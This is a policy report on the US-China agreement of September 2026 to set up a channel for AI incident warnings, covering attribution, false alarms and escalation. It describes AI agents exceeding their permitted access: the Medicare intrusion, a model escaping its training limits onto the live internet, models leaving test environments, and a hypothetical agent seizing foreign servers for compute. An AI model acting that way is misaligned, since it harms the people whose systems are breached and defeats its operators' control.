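# A US-China channel for reporting AI incidents that could be mistaken for attacks

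## What an AI incident channel is and what the two governments have agreed

An AI incident channel is a standing arrangement through which one government can quickly and officially warn another that an AI system has caused serious harm or is about to. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set one up. The hope is that if one country's networks fail because of an accident, a criminal, or a program acting on its own, its officials would learn the cause early and not mistake the failure for an attack by the other state. Each government described the channel in only one sentence when announcing the agreement, and most of the few other public details come from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

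Take a made-up case. An American company is running an AI agent, meaning a program that pursues a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. The task needs more computing power than the agent has. It gets out of the company's test environment, breaks into servers in several Chinese provinces to use theirs, and on the way knocks out a hospital group's records system and the crane scheduling at a port. Nobody in Washington ordered this, and nobody there knows about it yet. What network defenders in China can see is a skilled intrusion, coming from American addresses, that is hurting civilians. It is seven in the evening in Beijing and three in the morning in California. Within hours the defenders have to tell their leaders whether the country is under attack, and the leaders have to choose between waiting, cutting connections and hitting back. An engineer at the company may already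 have the answer on a screen, with no obvious way to get it to Beijing. (The case works just as well with the countries swapped.)

Something like the first half of this has already happened. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) listed the episode among the reasons for public alarm that summer. Because Australia is an American ally, an American company could probably count on a fair hearing there, but much less so if the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry.

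### The terms

In this report, an *AI incident* is a single event in which an AI system's failure, misuse, compromise or unexpected behaviour causes or threatens serious harm. The runaway agent is an example of what specialists would call *unexpected autonomous behaviour*, meaning actions that the developer or operator neither ordered nor foresaw. A thief who steals a model and uses it to attack a bank would cause a very different kind of AI incident.

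*Attribution* means finding out who caused an event and on whose orders. The second part can be harder. The Chinese defenders might trace the traffic to the company's servers by midnight and still not know whether an American intelligence agency was behind it. The basic case for a channel is that a government that knows it gave no such order can at least say so. Without that information, the two sides risk *inadvertent escalation*, a conflict that grows because one side sees an act as hostile when the other did not intend it that way.

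A *notification* is a factual message about an incident, sent voluntarily or under an agreement, and not used to accuse or negotiate. In the example, it might name the company and state when the agent escaped, what kinds of system the agent is likely to enter and what the company is doing to stop it. The *incident channel* is everything used to deliver a notification, including the equipment, the people on duty and the procedures they follow.

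A *hotline* is a dedicated communication link between governments or armed forces for use in a crisis. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that some people had likened the new channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, which it resembles only loosely. Leaders can use a hotline to say anything, including threats, and they normally use it after a crisis has begun. An incident channel would carry a narrower kind of message between lower-ranking officials, ideally before their leaders faced a crisis. It could run over a hotline, but two duty offices with a secure link and a common form would be enough.

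Both are what diplomats call *confidence-building measures*, agreed practices meant to lower the risk that one side misreads the other. The standard example is advance notice of missile tests. Reporting AI incidents wouldn't require a country to give up its models, just as giving notice of tests doesn't require it to give up its missiles. This helps explain how two governments racing each other in AI could agree on a channel at all. It also makes the agreement weak evidence of trust between them.

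### From Woodside to Washington

In November 2023, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that their officials should talk about the risks of advanced AI. The officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and each side gave its own account of the meeting. The Americans had complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no second meeting.

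A few weeks later, in June 2024, Christian Ruhl, a researcher at the charity Founders Pledge, proposed a hotline between Washington and Beijing specifically for AI incidents. The governments took more than two years to agree to anything of the kind. In the meantime, Biden and Xi reached a narrower agreement at Lima in November 2024, affirming that humans, and not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That principle covers how each government runs its own forces. It gave neither government anyone to call, and it would not have helped with the hospital group or the port.

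In April 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, cited a leap in hacking ability when it limited its new Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their own software. Two months later the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but a less clear practical gain in finding them. An agent has to exploit flaws to get into a stranger's server, so the runaway agent in the example had become easier to imagine.

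At their summit in Beijing in May, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. The Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed this on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo talked about promoting AI's development and improving its governance. His reported remarks did not mention incidents or warnings, so the incident channel seems to have entered the official agenda between May and September. Specialists on the two countries' technology ties were guarded about the summit. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, which collects their comments, refers in its introduction to the "uncertain promise" of the newly announced channels.

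The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a July Reuters report that US and Chinese officials would meet before Xi's visit to the United States on 24 September. They were to discuss the risks of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) and the tensions caused by the race to build them. These would be the first US-China talks on AI under the Trump administration.

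In the weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk all called for stricter regulation of frontier AI development, and Amodei argued that this would require cooperation between the United States and China. Neither government welcomed the idea at first. According to ChinaTechNews.com, Trump dismissed the existential fears as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while the Chinese leadership and state-backed media accused Amodei of fearmongering to help America. Both governments had softened their positions by the time Xi arrived.

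The channel took shape in trade talks on the weekend of 19 and 20 September, when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads for China on trade, for an eighth round of economic consultations. Berkowitz reported that Bessent concentrated there on creating the channel. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) described the American proposal as an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the weekend's exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive", a phrase Chinese officials use for most meetings that do not go badly. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that four days later the Commerce Ministry spokesperson He Yadong called the AI talks the two countries' "first dialogue" on the subject, held under the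 trade consultation mechanism. That description apparently leaves out the 2024 Geneva meeting.

A finance minister, a vice premier for the economy and their trade teams negotiated the channel. Military officers and cyber defenders would seem a more natural choice to run a warning system, and it is still unsettled which office should host it.

### The two texts of September 2026

Xi's state visit ran from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit late on the night of the 25th, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) on the 26th. AI is the seventh of the eight items in the Chinese document. In a separate sentence after the list, the ministry also promises a memorandum between the two militaries on crisis communication.

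So there are two parallel statements, and the agreement has to be read off both. On AI they run to three sentences each, and ChinaTechNews.com Staff quoted the two passages one after the other. They match so closely that somebody must have negotiated the wording. The differences are these:

| Point | US text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| State of the dialogue | "The two countries established" it | "The two sides agree on the establishment of" it |
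| Its name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The difference that drew attention was the name. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and the White House announced that both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead. The Chinese text does not mention any such agreement. Chinese state media have since used both terms, writing "AI" for Xi's remarks at the leaders' November meeting and "super intelligence" for Trump's.

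For now, "SI" and "AI" are two labels for one technology. On 29 September Trump signed an executive order on the name, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on that order explains that it replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, likewise described the change as a matter of preferred vocabulary in federal documents and communications. In older usage, a superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far outperforms people at almost everything, and a channel for "SI incidents" in that sense would not cover an ordinary agent that wrecks a port's software. The difference in wording is more a nuisance than a disagreement, although an official looking for a reason not to report something could perhaps use it.

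The dates differ, though the difference may well be trivial. A meeting in October would have fit the American wording but not the Chinese. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a news flash sent on the 26th, also placed the next round in November. The American and Chinese texts both call the coming meeting the "next" exchange, which implies an earlier one, and the previous weekend's talks fit that description.

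The two sentences about the channel are the same apart from the label and the tense of "agree". This is the best evidence of a real agreement, because each government published the commitment in its own name and neither has to rely on the other's account. The commitment is small, though. They agreed "to establish" a channel, so it did not yet exist on 26 September. Neither text includes "serious" before "incidents" or mentions national security. The qualifier that Stan reported from the American proposal was dropped, and no public source explains whether China objected to it or the drafters just wanted a short sentence.

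ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), an Associated Press report, found no major breakthroughs in the summit and called the Chinese statement light on details. But it also quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who gave more weight to the working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms. Wang saw these as an attempt to make stability between the two countries "more durable and institutionalized", and so less dependent on the two leaders getting along. That is a fair account of a channel's purpose, but whether this one will achieve it depends on details that did not exist in September.

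The two governments also said different things about where the dialogue should lead. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan quoted this remark alongside a rejection of any "globalist scheme of control". On 28 September a reporter asked Guo whether the US-China dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. Guo answered that China wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel for global AI governance and was willing to keep talking to Washington as well, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

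An alert line can work despite this disagreement, since two duty offices can pass each other messages without agreeing on global governance. Adding obligations would cause trouble, because a binding duty to report, or an outside body to check the reports, would begin to look like what Kratsios ruled out. Trump was also wary, and said at the time of the September summit that new guardrails might make the United States lose its lead.

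### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Little further news of the channel emerged in the six weeks after the summit. On 10 November, Bessent spoke at the New York gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a nonprofit that promotes contact between the two countries, and the Treasury released his prepared text the same day. Most of the text was about trade, and Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) took its headline from a line about economic ties. The short AI passage added more about the channel than anything since September.

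Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The two sides expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of them. According to a paraphrase in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026), they had also agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* described the planned channel as one for rapid warnings.

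The minister again used the word "serious" and added "direct" and "rapid." These words show what the American side has in mind, but they are poor evidence of what China has accepted, because they come from one speech to a friendly audience and no Chinese official is on record repeating them. Xinhua covered the same dinner. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026) reports that the two countries are "currently establishing" a dialogue on artificial intelligence to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, but it does not mention the alert channel.

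Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Bessent had said in New York that this meeting would advance the dialogue, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) went further, referring in its summary to a "new Shenzhen dialogue". The reported results were general. According to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to communicate and coordinate more closely against the security risks of AI and to keep it always under human control. Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. They agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Xinhua's account mentions neither the AI dialogue nor the incident channel.

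Xi's emphasis had shifted a little since September. At the White House he had spoken of guarding together against the "misuse or malicious use" of AI, which suggests criminals and terrorists. His newer emphasis on human control is closer to the problem of runaway agents. Two sentences from two readouts are weak evidence of a shift. But Xi has now endorsed cooperation on both kinds of event, and an incident channel has to deal with both.

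As of early December 2026, there is no public record that the November exchange took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* still described the talks as upcoming. Officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen, where Bessent had planned to be, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange they had promised. They may also have missed the date. There is no public decision from such a session and no public announcement that the channel has opened.

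On the Chinese side, Guo's remarks of 28 September and Xinhua's reports on the New York dinner and the Shenzhen meeting all discuss AI but don't mention the channel. None of them was a natural place for technical detail, so the omission could easily mean nothing. Still, one American official has made almost all of the public case for the channel since September.

### What remains unspecified

The gap that observers spotted first was the missing definition. On the morning after the White House released its text, Berkowitz pointed out that nobody could tell which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Nothing published since has settled that, and the list of open points has grown:

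- The threshold. American officials have at different times attached the channel to national security threats, to "SI incidents" with no qualifier and to serious incidents. In the example, it is unclear whether the company's government should send word when the agent escapes, when it enters the first Chinese server, or only after the hospital loses its records.
- Whose incidents. Bessent's idea, as EconoTimes put it, is that either side could send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving "its models". That covers the runaway agent. It is less clear about a criminal in a third country who uses an American or Chinese model, and that is an event a government might badly want to disown.
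- Staffing. No public statement names the office that would send or receive an alert on either side, or commits anyone to be awake at three in the morning.
- Deadlines. "Rapid" and "prompt" are Bessent's side of the conversation, and no text gives a number of hours.
- Duties after an alert. The receiving government might have to acknowledge the message, ask its questions through the same office, or hold off on retaliation while it checks. The sender might owe updates, or technical help in shutting the system down. Neither government has publicly accepted any of these, and the September texts do not oblige either of them to send a warning in the first place.

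## How an AI failure can look like an attack

Officials who mistake an AI failure for another state's attack do so through a series of judgments. They notice that something is wrong, trace it to a country, presume that the country's government is behind it, infer what that government wants, and choose a response. Any of these judgments can go wrong because the officials lack a fact that someone else holds, and with AI the holder is usually a private company.

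The best-documented real case is the OpenAI agent's intrusion in Australia in June 2026. It did not come close to causing a confrontation, partly because the Australians did not notice it. But enough of the record is now public to consider what would have happened if the agent had intruded into a Chinese ministry's systems.

### The Medicare case

OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model for internal use, without the full safeguards of its public products. It gave the model research questions, including how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the company said the model should have answered from published statistics.

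The model had trouble finding the figures. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. At around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, eastern Australian time, it got into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures on the national health insurance scheme. It ran commands, read source code, copied internal files and credentials (passwords or access keys), and wrote files to the server. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government found evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records.

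Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed at the time. OpenAI said it learned of the access only in August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*). It had begun reviewing old training and testing runs after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had written up the incident internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI told Australia 29 days later by emailing a mailbox for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The email arrived at 2.42 am on 10 September. Staff first saw it the following afternoon, in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw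 on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator did not hear about it until nine days after the email arrived.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public at a press conference in New York (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). He had told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that both the delay and the use of a public mailbox were unacceptable. OpenAI apologised four days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and called the episode "a new kind of cyber incident".

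Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, then flew to Sydney to answer questions from a parliamentary committee. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), Kwon said the break-in was "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that Australia might never have discovered it without the company's email. OpenAI had delayed the email because it wanted more facts first. Kwon now thought it better to tell people early, even with partial information.

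### What the defenders would see

Suppose the question about skin medicines had concerned Guangdong, and the model had broken into a statistics server at the national health insurance agency in Beijing. An analyst watching live would see somebody fail to get into one health body, move straight to another, run commands there, copy source code and credentials, and leave files behind. That seems like too much effort for finding one number, and is about what one would expect from a spy who planned to come back.

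In its September email, OpenAI described one of those files as a small test file that the model had created and read back. That description may be accurate, but human intruders also write small test files, to find out whether a server will accept bigger ones. The analyst in Beijing can see the file but not the research question that led the model to the server.

An analyst also has to consider that an intrusion might be an accident. In its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet concluded that the government's processes for malicious activity were well designed and well tested, but were not built to recognise an incident like this one. Officials were unsure how novel the incident was, so they did not consider its wider implications early on, even though they already had a written explanation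 from the company. A defender without such an explanation would presumably classify the intrusion as an attack, the nearest existing category. The Albanese government has since accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

The intrusion may go unnoticed, as happened in Australia. That prevents immediate retaliation but only delays the danger. Chinese investigators might find the traces the following spring, while searching their networks for American intrusions during a dispute over Taiwan. By then the traces would look like an old, well-hidden foothold. If the investigators also learned that the American company had known about it for months, it would be very hard to persuade them that the intrusion was innocent.

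### From a server to a government

Investigators normally start tracing an intrusion from network addresses, which identify a machine. To learn who rented the machine, they need help from its owner, and an American cloud company has no obligation to help the Chinese police. AI agents make tracing harder because they often work through other people's services. According to the statement in Gibson, OpenAI's agents used third-party browsing and download services to take statistics from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The institute's records may therefore point to companies that were not responsible for the agents' actions.

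Investigators also compare an intruder's tools and habits with those of groups they already know. A new model has no record to compare. It probably learned many of its hacking methods from public writing, so they could resemble the methods of several known groups at once, including some that work for governments.

Even if investigators trace an incident to an American company, they still have to decide whether the American government was behind it. The state of relations can influence that decision more than the technical evidence does. In February 1998, when the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, somebody broke into several unclassified Pentagon computers. Some of the traffic had passed through the United Arab Emirates, and American officials suspected Iraq. The intruders turned out to be two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had been coaching them.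 Investigators took weeks to establish this, even though two of the three were within the FBI's jurisdiction.

A Chinese official investigating an intrusion by an OpenAI model would have better grounds for suspicion than the Americans had in 1998, because OpenAI has worked for the Pentagon since 2025. An American official investigating an intrusion by a Chinese company's model would point to China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. In Australia, a reporter asked Albanese whether "a state actor" might be behind the incident, even though an ally's company had already been named and had apologised.

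If Beijing had telephoned Washington on the morning of 19 June, the answer would not have shown whether the incident was an attack. An honest American official would have said that the government knew of no such operation, and so would an official who was hiding one. Calling OpenAI would not have helped, because the company did not find the incident until August. A government knows, or can quickly find out, whether it has launched a missile, but because private companies run AI models on their own servers, it may not know what a model did the night before.

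OpenAI had the evidence all along in its records of what the model did, but nobody had read them. By the time of the hearing in Sydney, the company was going through about 50 petabytes of data, using some 7,000 dedicated processors and its own AI models, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The PM&C reviewers correctly said that developers have the clearest view of how their models behave, but a developer may still not have checked its records.

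A developer's first findings may also be wrong. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that it had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. In a statement 18 days later, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Between allies this is a minor correction, but a Chinese official who had passed on the first version to the leadership as a reason to stay calm would have been in an awkward position when the second came out.

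### Intent, and the choice of a response

Once officials have decided that a government is responsible, they try to work out its intent. Cyber intrusions are poor evidence of intent even when people carry them out. Ben Buchanan argued in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that a state breaking into a network to spy, or just to watch for threats to itself, takes most of the same steps as a state preparing an attack. The defender therefore can't safely assume the milder purpose. People who carry out an intrusion at least have some purpose to discover, but in the Medicare case a model was pursuing a goal that a company had given it, by means that nobody at the company had chosen.

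This undermines two clues that analysts normally rely on, the choice of target and signs of coordination. An intruder who goes for health records or port software usually wants what is there, but the OpenAI model went to a health agency because it was working on a question about skin cream. Several agencies hit within a short time look like a campaign, which suggests a state with a plan. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data within at least five Australian federal and state government websites, and it has notified more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents with its agents, but no plan connected these incidents. A company runs the same model many times on similar tasks, so a model that tends to force its way past obstacles will do so in many places.

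Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, gave two examples of how such behaviour might confuse Washington and Beijing. In the first, an autonomous American military craft malfunctions in the South China Sea, or loses contact with the rest of its swarm, and the US military wants to tell China's that the craft's actions are unintended. In the second, a civilian model in a third country starts accumulating money on the world's stock markets and trying to get into systems connected to critical infrastructure. China learns of this and wants to call Washington, and the two governments may have only minutes to act.

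The military example is easier for a channel to handle. The navy that owns the craft can see that it has lost contact and has every reason to say so at once. In the civilian example, neither government owns the system, and the developer may not understand what is happening. Ruhl writes of "minutes", but in the Australian case the developer took almost eight weeks to find out, and no one can send a warning about an incident they don't yet know about.

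Speed also affects the choice of response. Ruhl worried that AI would speed up war until humans lost control of it, which some Chinese experts call a "battlefield singularity". The pressure is less dramatic when an intrusion hits civilian networks, but defenders who think an attack is spreading still want to stop it before it reaches the next hospital. The surest way might be to disable the machines it is coming from, which belong to a leading American AI developer. The company's engineers would then see an intrusion from China with no visible provocation. Each government would see an apparent attack by the other, although only the Chinese intrusion would be deliberate.

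### The September escape

On 20 September 2026, the same weekend that Bessent and He Lifeng were discussing the channel, another OpenAI model got past its access limits. The agent was doing a search task in training and should have had access only to a stored copy of the web, but it reached the live internet and used a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and soon afterwards paused training, testing and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

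This time OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the newspaper Beijing Business Today (北京商报). OpenAI rated the incident as less serious than its earlier ones. A month later, the company announced that its frontier models would have no internet access during training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026).

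If the chatbot had been Chinese, its operator would probably have seen only a visitor typing questions, with nothing to misread. If Beijing had asked anyway, OpenAI could have truthfully answered the same day that the model was its own, that it had stopped, and what it had touched. The Medicare intrusion looked far more hostile, and nobody could have written such a message for two months. Most of the difference was due to monitoring, which companies have to improve themselves because no diplomatic arrangement can supply it.

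In its report on the September incident, OpenAI admitted that its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to run) had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet." That mistaken assumption matters more for the channel than the incident itself. If a Chinese ministry had complained of an intrusion that day, before the alarm went off, OpenAI might have replied in good faith that its model had no internet access and could not be responsible. The American government would have passed on this false denial, and its next denial would have been less credible.

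There is also some evidence of how the Chinese press covers such incidents when they do no harm in China. 北京商报, citing state television, attributed OpenAI's pause to a series of loss-of-control accidents. It relayed the company's account plainly and did not suggest that the US government was involved. It also addressed a rumour, from an interview with the American politician Andrew Yang, that the agent involved in July's Hugging Face break-in might have left instructions around the web for other AI systems to copy. OpenAI had not confirmed the rumour. Chinese readers have therefore at least encountered the idea that an American model can go out of control without anyone ordering an attack. This coverage doesn't show whether Chinese security officials would accept that explanation for a model found in a ministry's systems.

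### Two Cold War false alarms

Governments have mistaken a malfunction for an attack before, with much higher stakes. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack on the United States. Missile crews went on alert, fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. Officers meanwhile directly checked the satellites and radars that fed the warning system, and none had detected a missile. The alarm, caused by data from a training exercise that had got into the live system, was over in about six minutes.

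The Soviet Union learned of the error from the news, and Leonid Brezhnev complained about it in a secret message to President Jimmy Carter the following week. The Soviets were also in danger if a false alarm led American commanders to start a war.

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds and reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to decide what to tell his superiors, who were already on edge. Three weeks earlier, Soviet pilots had shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm. He did not fully trust the new satellite system, ground radar showed nothing, and it made no sense for the Americans to start a nuclear war with five missiles when they had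 over a thousand.

In both cases the people on duty had a few minutes to check a second source of information that did not depend on the one giving the alarm. Petrov also had a clear idea of what a real attack would look like, and the warning he received didn't match it.

Independent evidence about an AI incident is hard to find. Defenders in Beijing can check their own network records against each other, but these only show what the intruder did, not who sent it. The independent evidence is in the developer's records in California. An incident channel could deliver that evidence to Beijing, but it would come from the party under suspicion.

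Petrov's reasoning about the five missiles doesn't carry over either, because a capable state would try to keep a break-in at a health agency small and quiet. But the defenders have more time than Petrov had. Missiles could land in 25 minutes, while a government responding to an intrusion into a statistics server would lose much less by waiting a day. This is probably the most important difference between the two kinds of false alarm, and it favours the optimists.

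The 1979 error, in which an exercise leaked into a warning system and looked like an attack, has a counterpart in 2026. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three in which its models had left the test environment and reached real servers because an outside testing partner's network was misconfigured. Two affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Although the testers intended only an exercise, the models' access to those servers was an intrusion for the affected companies.

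### What the wargames show

Researchers cannot experiment with real crises, so they simulate them in wargames. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, describes a wargame set in a near-future East Asia where the United States, China and their neighbours all relied heavily on autonomous weapons, under varying degrees of human control. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The researchers also concluded that machines were likely to be worse than people at reading the other side's signals, particularly signals that it wanted to de-escalate.

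That is worrying, but it was one game, so it shows a way things could go wrong without indicating how often they would. The systems in it were also weapons that armed forces had deliberately sent into a confrontation. A training run that accidentally gets into a ministry's website is a different problem, because no commander has set it to attack at the slightest provocation and no commander is monitoring it.

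In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, had 214 national security experts play through a fictional US-China crisis in teams. They then had language models simulate the same teams. The models' choices broadly agreed with the experts' but differed on many particular actions, and could be more aggressive. Telling a model that its players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to its choices. The simulated players also agreed with each other far too readily in their discussions.

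The study compares people with models, so it bears on the channel only indirectly. If officials ask an AI system to help them interpret an ambiguous intrusion, as now seems quite likely, it may recommend force more readily than an experienced colleague would, and its advice may depend on which model they bought. The results are also a reason to be careful with wargames in which language models play every role. These are easy to run by the thousand, but Lamparth's team gives grounds to doubt that we can learn much about people from them. The models the team tested are now old, so newer ones may not show the same differences.

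*Wargame of Drones* (2022), a study by Erik Lin-Greenberg, points the other way. Groups of national security professionals had to respond to the loss of an aircraft, which had a pilot in some versions of the game and not in others. Those who had lost a drone chose milder responses. If this holds more generally, machines may make some crises safer, since people don't feel they have to avenge them. That would help if China shot down the malfunctioning craft in the South China Sea, but not much if an agent had shut down a hospital.

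None of these games was designed to test whether players would act differently if the other government notified them that an event was an accident. Such a game would not be difficult to run. The organisers could send a notification to half of the teams, and vary how soon it came and how much information it contained. Until somebody does this, the case that a notification would calm a crisis rests mostly on history and common sense.

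### How likely is a war by mistake?

Many scholars of international relations would say this worry is overdone, because states rarely fight over an accident or a misunderstanding. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Dan Reiter found three wars since 1816 that began because one side struck first, believing the other was about to attack: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War, and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. Leaders who fear an attack usually have other fears too, such as the losses a war would bring and the blame for starting it.

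Governments have let some terrible accidents pass without going to war. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Iran called it deliberate, which is the kind of misreading the channel should prevent. Yet even though the two governments loathed each other, Iran did not go to war over it and eventually took the matter to the International Court of Justice.

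Cyber incidents seem even less likely to start one. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan argued in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019) that states often can't retaliate quickly through computer networks, because preparing access to a worthwhile target takes months, and that the results are uncertain and often slight. Public pressure to retaliate is also limited. In *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that the Americans they surveyed were much less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack than against other kinds of attack with similar effects. The United States and China have accused each other of serious hacking for two decades, and neither has responded with military force.

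This argument is strong, and the Australian episode fits it well. A foreign company's model broke into a government system, and the result was a stern conversation, a taskforce and an apology. There is very little evidence that an intrusion by an AI agent would by itself bring the United States and China to war.

The false alarms on record are the ones somebody had time to check. Petrov's colleagues might have reported the same five missiles as real. The 1995 alarm, when Russian officers briefly mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a missile, might also have gone differently. Nobody knows how many such alarms can happen before one ends badly. These ended well, which is some evidence that the system is robust and some evidence of luck, but it's difficult to say how much of each.

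Timing also affects whether officials mistake an accident for an attack. Most cyber incidents have happened when neither government expected a war. In January 2020 an Iranian air defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner outside Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran had fired missiles at bases housing American troops in Iraq a few hours earlier, and the crew expected retaliation. On an ordinary night they would very likely have let the aircraft pass. AI agents act without regard to political tensions, so one could break into Chinese port software at any time. In a quiet week this would be a nuisance, but if the two navies were facing each other off Taiwan, officials might well take it for the opening move in a war.

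The total risk also grows with the number of incidents, even if each one is very unlikely to end badly. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten incidents a year reach one government's systems from the other's territory, and that each has one chance in a thousand of setting off an armed clash. The risk in any one year is then about 1 per cent, which is high for a war between nuclear powers. The one-in-a-thousand figure could easily be too high by a factor of a hundred. But the number of such incidents used to be roughly zero, and OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of incidents with its agents. The PM&C reviewers expect more incidents.

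Misreading an accident as an attack could also cause harm well short of war. Either government could retaliate with hacking of its own, arrest a company's staff, cut off network connections or call off the AI dialogue. These responses are much more likely than war, and the scholars who doubt that cyber incidents escalate would mostly agree that states do respond in such ways. Preventing them would make two duty offices and a secure link worthwhile. The channel would also do this more often than it would help avert a war, since most of the incidents it handled would happen outside a crisis.

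## Which incidents would be reported

Washington and Beijing have agreed to warn each other of "incidents" without defining the term. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries still lack shared criteria for when an event deserves a warning. At least four existing definitions, written for different purposes, differ on which past events count as incidents.

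### Four definitions

Ruhl's 2024 hotline proposal does not formally define a reportable incident, so readers have to infer its scope from the two scenarios: the stray American military craft in the South China Sea and the third country's model that starts breaking into infrastructure systems. Ruhl wanted the hotline to cover both military and civilian systems. An agreement could also require notice of major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems, which are plans rather than incidents. This makes the proposal the widest of the four in most respects, although it does not discuss stolen models or criminals.

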